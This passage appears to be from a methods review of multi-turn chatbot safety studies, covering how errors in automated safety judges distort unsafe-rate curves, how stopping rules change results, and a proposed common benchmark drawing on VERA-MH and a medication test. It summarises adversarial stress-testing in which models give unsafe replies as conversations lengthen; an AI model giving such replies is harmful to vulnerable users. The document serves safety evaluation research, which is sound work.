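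Llama Guard 4's labels in the study by Salmani and Lewis have no kappa at all, because nobody compared them with human labels.

How an error affects a curve depends on its type. Let p(t) be the true unsafe rate at turn t, s(t) the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and f(t) the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

m(t) = p(t) × s(t) + (1 − p(t)) × f(t)

If a judge catches a constant share s of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags a constant share f of the others, each measured slope is the true slope multiplied by s − f. In the medication test, GPT-4o caught 91% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged between 1% and 2% of the others, so measured slopes should be about 90% of the true ones. With a judge that caught 70% and wrongly flagged 10%, they would be 60% of the true ones, and the same model would have a flatter curve.

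An error that grows with the conversation is more serious. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 10% at every turn and the judge always catches 90% of unsafe replies. Suppose also that the share of safe replies the judge wrongly flags rises by half a percentage point per turn as the history becomes more alarming.

| Turn | True unsafe rate | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
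| 1 | 10% | 2% | 10.8% |
| 11 | 10% | 7% | 15.3% |
| 21 | 10% | 12% | 19.8% |

The measured rate nearly doubles although the model hasn't changed. The false slope is 0.45 points per turn, about the same as the later slopes of 0.4 to 0.5 points in Salmani and Lewis's curves. The decline in those curves may well be real, but a modest drift in the judge could produce the slow part of it. The early losses of 8 to 11 points per reply are far too steep for such a drift to explain.

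The usual validation wouldn't catch the problem. If people checked an equal number of replies from every turn in this example and pooled them, the judge would agree with them 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Both figures are better than those for DelusionEval's judge. Researchers have to check early and late replies separately. If they know s and f at each turn, they can then recover the true rate:

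p(t) = (m(t) − f(t)) / (s(t) − f(t))

Jamil and Schmitt reported agreement of 96.2% at turn 1 and 93.2% at turns 2 and 3. The errors made the measured decline smaller than the real one.

Judges also read different amounts of text. Owiredu-Ashley's three judges read only the attacker's goal and the latest reply. The judge used by Aquilina and colleagues read up to three earlier turns, and DelusionEval's judge read the entire history. Earlier turns can't influence a judge that reads only the latest reply, but such a judge may miss harm that depends on context, as much of the harm in the medication test does.

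The judge's errors can also differ between models. In the physicians' sample of 50 conversations per model, GPT-4o flagged an unsafe reply in 82% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's conversations and the physicians did in 92%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both figures were 100%. The true gap between two models in the same study can therefore be up to ten points larger or smaller than the gap in the judge's labels.

### When a conversation ends

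A study that ends each conversation at the first failure can't show whether the model would have recovered. If a study continues past the first failure, its unsafe rate at a later turn mixes first failures with replies from conversations that had already failed. Jamil and Schmitt published the counts for every sequence of labels, so readers can apply both stopping rules to the same data.

| Unsafe at turn 3 | All conversations | Only conversations with no earlier unsafe reply |
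|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 4% (12 of 334) |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 23% (38 of 167) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.0% | 47% (59 of 126) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83.4% | 36% (27 of 74) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 66% (27 of 41) |

Llama does worse than DeepSeek when every conversation continues, but better when conversations stop at the first failure. The second column doesn't show that Llama had become the safer model, because its 74 remaining conversations are only those that had not already failed.

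The rule also changes the slope. Between turns 2 and 3, GPT-5.4's unsafe rate fell by 10 points across all conversations, but it would have fallen by 35 points, from 58% to 23%, if each conversation had stopped at its first unsafe reply. A reader who compared the 35-point drop with the change in another study's per-turn rate would conclude that one model recovers much faster, even though both curves could describe GPT-5.4.

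Continuing the conversation after the first failure is the better rule for research, because researchers can still work out when that failure occurred and can also see the later replies. It costs more, and it is less realistic for some attacks, since an attacker who has obtained the content has no reason to keep asking.

### Which comparisons survive

The order of models within one study is the most reliable comparison, provided the gaps are large. In the medication test, 26 of the 28 pairs of models kept their order in at least 95% of statistical resamples. The two models that Sheoran and Hao tested with one attacker ended 75 points apart. Judge error could not plausibly explain that gap, though a different kind of user might change it.

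The direction of change is the next most reliable feature to compare. A curve can rise in one test because of that test's flaws, so agreement between tests with different flaws is stronger evidence than a steep slope in one. GPT-4o, for example, got worse both in Nicholls and colleagues' replayed conversation and in Kirgis and colleagues' chat-window tests with a live simulated user.

Slopes from different studies can't be meaningfully compared. GPT-5.4's rise of 45 points in one turn of the medication test is more than 700 times as steep as its rise of about 0.06 points per turn in DelusionEval. So even a tenfold difference between two models in two studies doesn't show which one declines faster.

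### The smallest common test

A common test wouldn't have to cover every kind of harm. To compare slopes, it would need at least the following:

1. Every model receives the same user messages and keeps its own earlier replies. At turns 1, 10 and 50, researchers branch off, send the same set of test messages and discard the answers, so that the questions don't change with length.
2. Every conversation runs to the end, and researchers publish a label for every reply.
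3. One dated version of one judge reads a fixed amount of earlier text. People check its labels separately at the shortest and longest lengths.
4. Researchers publish each model's dated version, system prompt, reasoning setting and randomness setting.
5. Every study includes the same open-weight model as a reference.

A shared reference model is most useful for linking studies whose other test conditions differ. Its weights don't change after release, so if its curve differs between two studies, the conditions are responsible. The size of that difference shows how much the conditions affect the reference model. Other models may respond differently to the same change, so the difference is only a rough guide to the size of the problem and can't be used to correct their curves exactly.

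The required sample sizes are manageable. If unsafe rates are around 30%, testing each model in 500 independent conversations at each length would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 or 12 percentage points between two models' declines. To detect a rise in a judge's false alarm rate from 2% to 7%, people would have to label about 270 safe replies from the shortest conversations and another 270 from the longest.

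VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, is probably the strongest candidate among the shared benchmarks of 2026. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) recommend running 100 simulated users twice each, for up to 30 turns, and used these settings to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Most of the team works at Spring Health, a mental health company. A judge answers up to 35 questions about each conversation and rates it on five criteria, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care.

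This sets the outcome, the judge's instructions and the range of users, but it doesn't produce a curve, because each rating covers a whole conversation and doesn't show when the harm began. Belli and colleagues rated whole conversations because a reply that is harmless once can become harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it, which is a fair objection to judging replies in isolation.

The stopping rule is also a problem. To make the simulated users more realistic, Belli and colleagues told them to leave if they expected nothing more useful, and many did, apparently out of frustration. Conversation length therefore depends on the model being tested, and a chatbot that frustrates users early has fewer turns in which to fail.

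There is better evidence of accuracy for this judge, GPT-4o, than for most. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version. On a scale similar to kappa, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. However, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians more on its own conversations (0.92) than on Gemini 3's (0.71), a difference too large to attribute to chance. The conversations had at most 20 turns, so the judge's accuracy at turn 30 is unknown.

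Bentley and colleagues instructed the simulated users to be more or less open about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. If one chatbot draws out a clear disclosure and another doesn't, they are tested under different conditions.

VERA-MH would be fairly cheap to adapt. Its judging step works on any finished conversation, so researchers could cut each one off after every reply and judge everything up to that point. For a 30-turn conversation, the judge would read about 15 times as much text. Belli and colleagues put the cost of a full evaluation at about $220 per company tested, so the adapted version would cost at most about $3,300. The questions would also need to change, because the rating depends on the worst thing a chatbot has done so far, which would hide many recoveries. The simulated users would have to stay until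 the end of the conversation.

The medication test already meets more of the conditions. Its user messages are fixed, every conversation runs to the end, every reply has a label, and physicians checked the judge at each turn. Jamil and Schmitt plan to release it. However, it has only three turns, which are too few to show whether a decline continues, and it doesn't repeat the same test message at each turn.
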